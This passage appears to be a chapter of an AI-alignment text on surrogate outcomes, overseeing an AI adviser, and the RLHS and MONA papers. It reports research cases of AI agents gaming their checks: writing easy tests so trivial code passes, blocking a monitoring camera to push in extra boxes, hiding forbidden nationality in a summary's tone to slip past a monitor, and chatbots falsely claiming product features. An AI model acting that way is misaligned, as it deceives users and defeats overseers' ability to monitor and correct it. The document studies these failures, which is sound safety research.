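In the hundred-proposal example, the city expects 2.0 from its present choice. If research raised the reliability of the friendship forecasts from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected result would rise by about 0.23. Raising it to 0.5 would add only 0.06, and to 0.3 about 0.01. Modest research is nearly worthless here because the city would still choose a measurable proposal almost every time. An overseer who judged each small study separately might therefore never begin a research programme that is worth paying for as a whole. Making the forecasts for measurable proposals perfect would add 0.24,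 so the research budget could easily go to outcomes that are already well measured.

The preschool city could trace the former pupils of an old play-based programme and interview them about their friends and families. One city might not find this worth the cost, but hundreds of cities face the same choice, so a national government or the adviser's developer would have more reason to pay. In Neth's model, finding out and pursuing what people really value is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss from maximising the proxy. In the learning and friendship example, that loss is about 2.4 (6.6 minus 4.25).

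### Keeping options open

The city could also avoid committing itself. Suppose programme A is certain to be worth 1, while B is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2, an average of 0.5. If the city had to make a permanent choice now, it should take A. If it could first run B in a few classrooms and learn its value for certain, it would choose B half the time and A the other half, for an expected value of 2, so the trial would be worth up to 1.

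Most of that benefit disappears if the trial is unreliable. A one-year trial that gave the right answer 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after good news, B would be worth only 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, the same as A. At 70%, the trial would be worth 0.25. It is uncertain whether anyone could predict preschoolers' friendships at thirty that accurately after watching them for a year.

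Waiting longer can help later children if the city can still change programmes, but the results will come too late for the first ones. If every school switches to programme A, the teachers who know how to run B will retire, and after twenty-five years there will be no B pupils to compare with A's. Running B in a few schools and keeping in touch with its pupils would preserve the choice, but some children would then get what currently looks like the worse programme.

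## Using short-run indicators in place of long-run outcomes

The most common way to forecast a distant effect is to measure something early and infer the distant effect from it. The city in the preschool example could test the children after a year, look up how earlier children with similar scores turned out, and use that to rate the adviser's recommendation. An early measurement used in place of a long-run outcome is called a surrogate. For example, cancer researchers often measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, because survival takes much longer to observe.

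### Prentice's criterion

Children with high test scores at six may well do better at thirty, but a programme that raises scores won't necessarily improve their adult lives. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard for surrogates, the indicators used in place of the true outcome. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, he required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

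*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four conditions that put this standard into practice:

- The treatment affects the long-run outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The outcome depends on the surrogate.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome is independent of the treatment.

The last condition is the demanding one, and it often goes by the name of Prentice's criterion. Let *T* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate, *X* a person's background before treatment and *Y* the long-run outcome. The criterion is then

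*Y* ⊥ *T* | *S*, *X*,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In the preschool case, anyone who knows a child's test score and family background would learn nothing more about the child's life at thirty by finding out which programme the child attended. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A measurement can also meet it for one treatment and fail it for another.

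A programme can violate the criterion even if it works entirely through test scores. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an algebraic example that fits the preschool case. Let *T* be 1 for programme A and 0 for programme B, and let *U* be the help a child gets at home, which affects both the test score and adult life:

*S* = *T* + *U* and *Y* = *S* + *U*.

Moving a child from B to A raises both the score *S* and the adult outcome *Y* by one point. But among children in B, *S* equals the help at home *U*, so *Y* = 2*S*. A forecaster who learned from those children would expect each extra point on the test to raise the adult outcome by two points, and so would predict twice the real benefit from A. The children with high scores also had more help at home, and the forecaster has attributed the effects of that help to the scores.

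Hidden causes like this can produce a surrogate paradox, in which the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a website could increase people's activity in the short run but keep fewer of them in the long run. Statisticians are working on corrections, including the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

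### Combining several early measurements

A single test score probably misses much of what a preschool does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one forecast of the long-run outcome. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect older records that contain *S*, *X* and *Y* for the same people. Nobody needs to know which treatment these people received.
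2. Use the records to estimate E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], the average outcome for people with each combination of early measurements and background. This is the surrogate index.
3. Run a new experiment that compares two treatments, and record *S* and *X* for everyone in it.
4. Use the index to predict each person's outcome, then subtract the average prediction in one group from the average in the other.

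Suppose, with invented numbers, that older records cover test scores and teachers' ratings of social skills. With the other measurement held fixed, 4 more children in 100 do well at thirty for each standard deviation increase in test scores, and 6 more for each standard deviation increase in social skills. In a one-year trial, programme A raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations compared with programme B but lowers social skills by the same amount. The index puts A behind B by 0.6 children in 100 (0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.6). If the records had contained only test scores, and the two measurements had a correlation of 0.5, each standard deviation of test scores would have appeared to be worth 7 children in 100 (4 + 0.5 × 6), because children with higher scores also tend to have better social skills. The index would then have put A ahead by 2.1 children in 100 (0.3 × 7).

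The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** within the new experiment, people with the same background would on average do equally well under a given treatment, whichever group they are in. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy:** Prentice's criterion holds for the early measurements taken together.
- **Comparability:** people with the same *S* and *X* have the same range of outcomes in the older records as in the new experiment.

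Comparability fails if children who scored well in 2002 had better job prospects than equally high scorers will have in 2051. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when the outcomes appear only in the older records and the treatments only in the new experiment. The city could therefore have unlimited data of this kind and still see no sign that the index was wrong.

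### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people in Riverside to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run Riverside results, built the index from 13,725 people in three other places, and tried to predict the long-run results from the early ones.

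| Early data used | Effect on employment during that period | Index's forecast of the nine-year effect | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | 0.4 |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | 0.6 |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | 0.7 |

After eighteen months, the index's estimate was very close to the real effect, while assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate almost twice the real effect. The index did nearly as well on earnings, forecasting an effect of $239 a quarter when the real effect was $249.

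The three-month forecast was badly wrong, yet it had the smallest standard error in the table. A standard error measures only the uncertainty from who happened to be in the samples, so it can be small even when an assumption has failed. Athey and colleagues could tell that eighteen months was enough because they could compare the forecast with the nine-year results.

They also used those results to test the assumptions. With eighteen months of data, surrogacy passed, since the programme had almost no remaining effect on employment among people with the same early record. Comparability failed, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early record and background, a gap too large to put down to chance. The forecast could still be accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when one group's average is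 subtracted from the other's.

Without the assumptions, the early data would have done little to narrow down the effect on employment. Athey and colleagues could only place it between −18.6 and +12.4 points when they dropped surrogacy alone, and between −7.6 and +19.4 points when they dropped comparability alone.

Job training was also a fairly easy case, because the index predicted employment from earlier employment, and the first eighteen months made up a sixth of the nine years it was predicting. A preschool index would have to predict adult health, work and family life from what a six-year-old can do. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched real long-run results, but each preschool index would take decades to check.

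### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and killed patients

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, but as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explained, nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death. The trial took survivors whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

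The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. In the final count, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. A second stage of the trial tested another drug and ended early in 1992, again because more patients on the drug died.

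Surrogacy was the assumption that failed. The drugs suppressed harmless-looking extra beats but, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes, they could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. A patient taking one of the drugs therefore had a different chance of survival from an untreated patient with the same number of extra beats. Among untreated patients, those with fewer extra beats did live longer, so an index built from their data would have favored the drugs.

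The harm also depended on who took the drugs. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in hearts damaged by a recent heart attack. It argues that doctors went too far when they stopped giving such drugs to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

### School gains that fade and come back

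Surrogates can also make a good programme look useless. David Deming found that test-score gains from Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families, faded as the children grew up, but that benefits appeared in early adulthood. Raj Chetty and colleagues found a similar pattern in Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment with class sizes in the first years of school.

The likely explanation is that test scores missed part of what the children had gained. Athey and colleagues give smaller classes as an example of a treatment that may raise earnings through non-cognitive skills, such as self-control, which standardised tests don't fully measure. If so, the benefits persisted even when test scores didn't show them.

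Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations at age six but by only 0.1 at age eleven. Suppose also that each standard deviation gained means 5 more children in 100 do well at thirty, and that better self-control, which the tests don't pick up, adds another 2.5 in 100.

| When the forecaster looks | Forecast from test scores | Real benefit at thirty |
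|---|---|---|
| Age six | 1.5 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Age eleven | 0.5 in 100 | 3 in 100 |

Waiting five years makes this forecast worse because the forecaster treats the fading scores as the programme's whole effect. The extra information would help a forecaster who interpreted it correctly. The surrogate misleads here as it did with the heart drugs, but in the opposite direction. If a city rewarded its adviser for test scores at age eleven, the adviser would learn to reject programmes like this one.

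### How websites choose early signals

Companies that recommend videos, posts or products face the same problem over shorter periods, and they can run thousands of experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities discussed at a workshop. In a typical problem, a company changes how it ranks posts, observes users for seven days, and wants to know how many will still use the site every day in six months.

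The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same metric the company wants to improve in the long run, such as daily users after one week. The specialists found this hard to improve on. They thought short-run and long-run effects rarely had opposite signs, though they acknowledged that systematic public evidence was scarce.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares early forecasts from a surrogate index at Netflix with results after two months. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect. But about 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so much of this agreement came from changes with no detectable effect. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also looked good after two months. The index missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results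 would have supported.

Short-run effects can reverse when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook removed its penalty for clickbait, along with other quality controls, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

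Companies can look for a signal that depends more on quality. Pinterest, where people save pictures and links to their own collections, chose as its signal whether users return to look at what they saved. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, trained Pinterest's recommender to predict which items a user would both save and revisit. They counted a tap on a saved item as a revisit if it came within a week of the save, but counted scrolling past the item only on the day of the save, because taps were more closely correlated with later activity.

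A test of the new recommender ran from April to June 2025 on about 12 million users, with another 12 million as a comparison group. Active users rose by 0.10%, and total time on the site by 0.39%. Pinterest then adopted the system on a part of the site that serves more than 500 million people, where even a 0.10% gain is valuable.

The experiment supports using revisits to keep people active for two months. It doesn't show that they were more satisfied, or that the gain would last for years. Jiang and colleagues caution that people who revisit quickly may simply be more active to begin with. Under the new system, saves rose most for topics such as beauty and architecture, which people tend to revisit, and fell for topics such as health and finance. Someone who saves medical advice may follow it and never need to look at it again.

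Another option is to ask people whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video recommender that learned from users' answers to questionnaires. In a live test on 5.1% of the main traffic, both reported satisfaction and viewing time improved. Reported satisfaction is closer to what users want, but Christiano and colleagues worried that an agent would learn to manipulate this proxy.

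### What changes when an agent tries to raise the surrogate

A surrogate can predict well in old records because nobody was trying to raise it at the time. One specialist at the workshop described a company that finds a link between activity at seven days and activity at sixty, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity at day seven goes up, but people who respond to a reminder differ from those in the old data who came back because they enjoyed the site.

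Suppose a child's test score is *S* = *u* + *g*, where *u* is real skill and *g* is practice at taking tests. Only skill helps in adult life, so the adult outcome is *Y* = *u*. In the old records, *u* and *g* are uncorrelated, and *u* has a variance of 1 while *g* has a variance of only 0.1, because schools differed little in how much test practice they gave. Test scores in those records therefore explain 91% of the variation in adult outcomes, which makes them a very good surrogate.

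Suppose the adviser now designs the lessons, and an hour of teaching adds 1 point to *u* while an hour of test practice adds 5 points to *g*. An adviser trained to raise scores will choose practice. Each hour of it raises the score by 5, and the index forecasts a gain of about 4.5 in adult outcomes, but the real gain is zero. The forecast is wrong because the old records, though accurate, came from schools that hardly ever chose test practice over teaching.

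Adding more measurements makes this kind of shortcut harder. Athey and colleagues point out that an advertiser who counts both clicks and time spent on the website is less likely to be fooled by clickbait, and that using several tests reduces "teaching to the test". But an agent that can try many strategies may find a shortcut that raises several measurements at once.

Optimising a surrogate sometimes works. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of deciding which customers should receive a treatment meant to raise revenue. A policy that targeted a surrogate index for eighteen-month revenue still did well when judged by actual revenue. The index was a better target than revenue in the first six months, which did not lead to a detectable improvement on what the company was already doing. But the policy could only choose who received the treatment. It could not invent new treatments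 that raised early revenue at the expense of later revenue, whereas an AI adviser that writes its own lesson plans has much more freedom.

### Whether an amplified overseer could notice

The surrogate index is E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], so it gives the same forecast for a score of 80 whether the child learned to read or memorised the answers. An overseer can also look at the action *a* that produced the score and estimate E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, *a*]. If assistants read the adviser's lesson plans and find four hours of test practice a week, the overseer can discount the higher scores. This second estimate doesn't require surrogacy, but the overseer has to judge an action that may be missing from the old records.

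Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide, one of the heart drugs, to dangerous heart rhythms. Chalmers (2015) writes that systematic reviews published in the late 1980s showed that drugs of this kind were probably lethal, yet doctors kept prescribing them. An overseer with thousands of assistants could have found and read those reviews and rejected the drugs without waiting for the trial.

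Other evidence was unpublished or easy to misread. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. Among patients still available for testing after six weeks, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregular heartbeats, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against irregular heartbeats and noted that they hadn't designed the trial to study survival. They also struggled to get the results published, and assistants couldn't have read them before publication.

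There was also a persuasive argument for the drugs, because extra heartbeats can turn into a fatal rhythm. Many philosophers of medicine take the case as a lesson in trusting statistics over explanations of how a treatment works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Bennett Holman's objection that the case doesn't support this lesson because the drug industry's money distorted the evidence. If he is right, an overseer would also need to ask who produced the evidence, since an adviser that supplies the reasons for its own recommendation also has an interest in the verdict.

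Statistical checks can miss a failure of surrogacy even when some long-run outcomes have arrived. Chen studied experiments in which long-run outcomes were known for only some participants, and compared the surrogate index with a method that uses those outcomes to correct its predictions. A large gap between the two estimates is a sign that surrogacy has failed. In data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by about 25%, and the true effect fell within its 95% margin of error only 7.2% of the time. The check still raised a warning in only 11% of attempts.

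On data from about 14 million users, Chen's check did catch a similar failure. But larger samples also narrow the index's margins, so smaller violations can ruin it. When Chen increased a simulated experiment from 10,000 people to 100,000, the harmful but hard-to-detect violations became smaller but did not disappear. The preschool overseer faces a harder case than any of these tests, because none of the children will be thirty for another twenty-five years.

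Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very useful. They add that an index that works for one kind of change can mislead about another, and that old experiments go out of date. A city could still follow up former pupils of earlier programmes to check whether gains in test scores came with better lives. But if its adviser had since discovered a new way to raise test scores, the follow-up would not cover it, because those pupils never experienced it.

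## Judging before or after the outcome: two experiments with opposite advice

An adviser that learns from an overseer's judgments can earn a high score without helping anyone. It might describe a preschool programme so attractively that the overseer expects too much of it, or it might act later to make the results look better than they are. Two papers from 2025 each deal with one of these problems, and their advice conflicts. Liang and colleagues want evaluators to score an AI system's answer only after seeing what happened next, even if a model has to simulate it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues want the overseer to score each action on its expected usefulness and never on what followed.

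### How an answer can sway its own score

People who rate a chatbot's advice before seeing its results have to forecast those results, mostly from what the chatbot has told them. Liang and colleagues think training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. They call the result "positive illusion", in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good points and plays down bad ones.

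Their definitions show where the problem enters. Let *s* be the true state of the world when the conversation ends, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and let *z* be what the customer has in mind by then. EU(*s*, *z*) is the average benefit to a customer who acts on *z* when the world is in state *s*. The two values are

foresight value = E[EU(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from the customer's beliefs, and

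hindsight value = E[EU(*s*, *z*)], with *s* drawn from a world model's beliefs.

A world model predicts the state of the world and how the world will respond to people's actions. The conversation affects what the customer does in both formulas, but it affects how good that action appears only in the first.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and gains 1 from buying a suitable one, loses 1 from buying an unsuitable one, and gets 0 from buying nothing. The chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer becomes 95% sure that it does. The foresight value of the purchase is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An honest chatbot would have led the customer to buy nothing, for a value of 0, so training on foresight favours the lie.

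Suppose a simulator that isn't shown the chatbot's claim estimates a 10% chance of 8K. The lie then scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, because even with an estimate of 40% the lie scores −0.20, which is still worse than honesty. Lying scores better only if the estimate is above 50%, and the chatbot can't raise the estimate by lying more persuasively.

Liang and colleagues conclude that an AI system has no incentive to distort its world model's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it tells the user. This is true of what the system says, but the errors can still depend on which option it recommends. Suppose a simulator built from old school records predicts that 72 children in 100 will do well under programme A and 66 under B, when the true figures are 60 and 66. The preschool adviser will learn to recommend A in every city, and it can do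 so without writing any misleading sentences.

The paper also proves that longer hindsight brings an evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who sees the whole future. If benefits are discounted by a factor *γ* each year, an evaluator who sees *N* years ahead can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most *γ*^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference. With *γ* set to 0.97 for illustration, that limit is 94% for one year of hindsight and 45% for twenty-five. The proof covers only the error from stopping early, not the error from a simulator that gets the intervening years wrong.

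### The shopping adviser

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to test their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A customer wants a particular feature and can buy one of three products or none. The chatbot can see a table of each product's price and eight features, some of which are unspecified. The customer can learn about the features only by asking the chatbot.

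A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated how each purchase turned out, and chose which of two conversations had given better service. In the ordinary version of the training, it chose right after the customer's decision. In the hindsight version, it was first given some information about the result, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller language models as shop assistants.

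They measured the true benefit to customers separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

After ordinary training, one chatbot's average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true benefit was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. After hindsight training, the satisfaction rating was lower, at 0.41, but the true benefit was higher, at 0.18. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses.

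The chatbot in that comparison kept generating new answers during training, and a reward model scored them. When the researchers instead used a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, ordinary feedback did less damage, with a true benefit of −0.51, possibly because a chatbot that can keep trying new answers finds more ways to raise a customer's hopes.

When they also tested a weaker simulator, the chatbot's own model, which is about a tenth the size of the large one, the true benefit was 0.12 instead of 0.18. This supports their claim that imperfect simulation can help, although the simulator only had to work out whether a purchase suited the customer.

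Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and gave them product requirements such as 8K resolution. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a chatbot with ordinary training and ten used one with hindsight training. The researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

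| Result for real participants | Ordinary feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot with ordinary training, this rating had no detectable correlation with how much people benefited. It did correlate with benefit for the other chatbot, presumably because people who had heard accurate answers could tell whether they were about to get what they wanted.

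The researchers trained the chatbots only on the shop, but hindsight training also raised average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up facts, from 0.44 to 0.50. After ordinary training, the average was 0.43.

### Simulated hindsight as a forecast

Whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when someone asks about it, and in the simulated shop the answer was usually in the chatbot's table. An overseer who could read the table could therefore have judged the advice correctly without simulating anything. Liang and colleagues showed that a badly informed forecast makes a poor training signal, but they didn't compare simulated hindsight with a well-informed forecast, which is what an amplified overseer tries to produce.

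There are no data yet on how the preschool children will be doing at thirty, so a simulator can only forecast it. One run might have 58 children in 100 doing well and the next 75, while the average over a thousand runs might be 66. That average is the simulator's forecast, and the individual runs vary randomly around it, so the information limit still applies.

Simulated hindsight does change who makes the forecast and what they have heard. The overseer could get similar protection by asking an assistant to forecast the results of programme B without reading the adviser's case for it. The drawback is that the adviser may have real evidence, such as a pattern in the school records that the assistant has missed. Informed oversight requires the overseer to learn what the adviser knows, but simulated hindsight keeps the adviser's words from the forecaster. The overseer might have other assistants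 check the adviser's factual claims and pass on only those they confirm, though this wouldn't help with knowledge the adviser can't put into words.

A simulator of long-run outcomes also has to imitate people, and current language models do this unevenly. *TellOnce* (2026) compares simulated users with five real AI researchers who were correcting a coding assistant. The simulation recovered the preference behind a researcher's correction in about 67% of 357 cases. Missing a third of these preferences would be a serious problem in a shop, and a bigger one in a simulation that had to get thousands of decisions right in a row.

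*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tests language models that play students with a particular misunderstanding. Feedback should help real students more when it addresses their actual mistake. The simulated students responded almost as much to feedback about a different mistake, and tended to drop the misunderstanding and solve the problem afresh. Models that were better at solving problems were worse at staying in the role. A simulator built from such students would probably make almost any lesson look effective, so it would be little use for choosing between two preschool programmes.

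Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture cause and effect in complex, multi-stage processes. They suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold. A simulation of twenty-five years of childhood and early adult life would have to include schools, families and employers that react to one another.

### Rewarding each step on foresight

Farquhar and colleagues start from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. They are most concerned with multi-step hacks, in which an early step may look harmless and earn nothing extra but prepares for a later step that earns a great deal. An overseer who checks each step separately may never see anything wrong.

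Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits early steps with later rewards. At step *i* the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

*r*ᵢ + *γ* *r*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*² *r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces this with

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the action and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The approval is a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and the overseer makes it without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only when the overseer can see in advance why the action is useful.

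In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, solved programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests for a program, and a second copy of the model scored them for correctness but not thoroughness. Then it wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

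One of the problems was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. An agent could write ten correct tests, all using triangles that do, and then submit a program that always answers yes. The test-writing step carried a tenth of the weight of the programming step, so, ignoring some small penalties, the agent would earn 0.1 for the tests and 1.0 for the program, a total of 1.1. If it instead wrote thorough tests and an honest program that passed 60% of them (an invented figure), it would earn only 0.7. Ordinary training uses these totals, so it favours the easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 with either set of tests, so training doesn't favour the easy ones.

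Farquhar and colleagues ran each kind of training ten times. The agents with ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents, but wrote programs that did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The ordinary agents had learned to write tests whose correct answers were all the same. Both groups received exactly the same scores for the same behaviour. The approval didn't reward thoroughness, so MONA's advantage here came from removing a bad incentive, not from an especially good forecast.

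### Blocking the camera

The researchers varied the quality of the forecast in a small grid world. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and its designers want it to push in only one. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole for 2 points. Each move subtracts 0.01 points, so the second point would offset 100 extra moves, more than the 50 the game allows in total.

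Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent planned only one move ahead and relied on approval to account for later consequences. The researchers based that approval on each position's value to an ideal agent that pushed in one box and stopped. With this perfect forecast, the MONA agent behaved as the researchers intended.

They then added random errors to the forecast. The agent did the intended task less reliably as the errors grew, but even with large errors they could still find a planning horizon longer than one move that gave good performance without any hacking. An agent given no approval had to plan further ahead to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent whose approval came from a very noisy forecast.

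These errors were random. An overseer who relied on misleading preschool records might instead make errors that are all in the same direction, which more planning by the adviser wouldn't correct.

The paper's appendix gives another view of how the forecast limits the agent. Suppose the approval equals the result that an expert would achieve by taking over after the agent's action. A MONA agent that maximises the total perfectly will then do at least as well as the expert from every starting point, because it picks the best next action at each step, which the expert might not do. If the approval reflects a perfect expert, the agent will be perfect too. Both results concern the reward that the designers wrote down, and both assume that the overseer knows how well the expert would do, which in the preschool case would itself require a twenty-five-year forecast.

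Forecasts that a system has to learn may be much less useful than the ones the researchers supplied. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) first checked Farquhar and colleagues' released data. Among the neural-network agents in the grid world, the one with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple statistical models trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best resulting agent never hacked, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

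That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. Heath also ran most of the new configurations only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might produce a competent, safe agent or bring the hacking back, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned forecast can replace a perfect one.

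### When approval comes from results

An overseer might try to improve its approval by looking at what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a task in which an agent summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and decides whether to accept it by reading only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Each decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't, so the best average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

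The agents with ordinary training scored above 0.4, although a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. They had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, one agent described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher whose figures were identical. When the researchers switched the nationalities on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities made little difference to their scores.

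The researchers then changed how they calculated approval for the summary. They had a frozen copy of the model, no longer learning, make the loan decision based on the summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent still optimised only one step at a time and couldn't make plans with its future self, but the reward hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality.

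This result is a warning for simulated hindsight, because RLHS also has a simulated person act on the agent's words and then scores what happens. In the shop, a good assistant should lead the customer to the purchase that scores best, but in the loan task, leading the person to the best-scoring decision meant covertly including a fact that the designers had forbidden. The difference is that the final score in the shop matched what the customer needed, while the one in the loan task rewarded decisions based on nationality. Showing an evaluator the outcome helps when the outcome score is right, but when the score is wrong, it spreads the error to earlier steps.

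### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways an overseer could produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the later ones, approval depends more on achieved results.

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and predicts whether the agent's action would help. This is very safe but restrictive, because the overseer will reject the start of any plan that only the agent could complete.
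2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues used approval of this kind in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. This allows more sophisticated plans, but the predictor may not have the overseer's interests at heart.
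4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, or in the real world, and uses the resulting score. The agent may then nudge the overseer into completing a reward hack without realising it.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. This is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.
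6. The overseer waits for the real result and calculates the reward from it, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. This gives no protection.

RLHS most resembles the simulation in which the overseer finishes the task, except that a simulated customer takes the overseer's place. Farquhar and colleagues haven't tested everything on the list, and they leave finding the best balance between safety and creativity to later research.

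An amplified overseer who forecasts with the help of AI assistants is close to delegating to a more powerful predictor. The danger depends on the question the predictor has to answer. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without having to say how the agent would get it. A city that set up a market on the preschool children's recorded success at thirty would have the same problem, because traders would make money by predicting the records, including any errors in them. The overseer's assistants would need to forecast how the children will actually be doing and report any reason to expect the records to differ.

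### Persuasion and tampering

The two papers are partly about different kinds of cheating. Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic answer works within one step, and they say MONA can't prevent this. Their causal analysis shows that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. They add that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it may make this worse.

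Even so, they think it will be safer to train future superhuman systems on foresight and to deal with persuasion by other means, such as giving the overseer AI help. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could usually monitor and correct. MONA would also reduce performance, since an overseer relying on foresight would probably never have approved AlphaGo's move 37.

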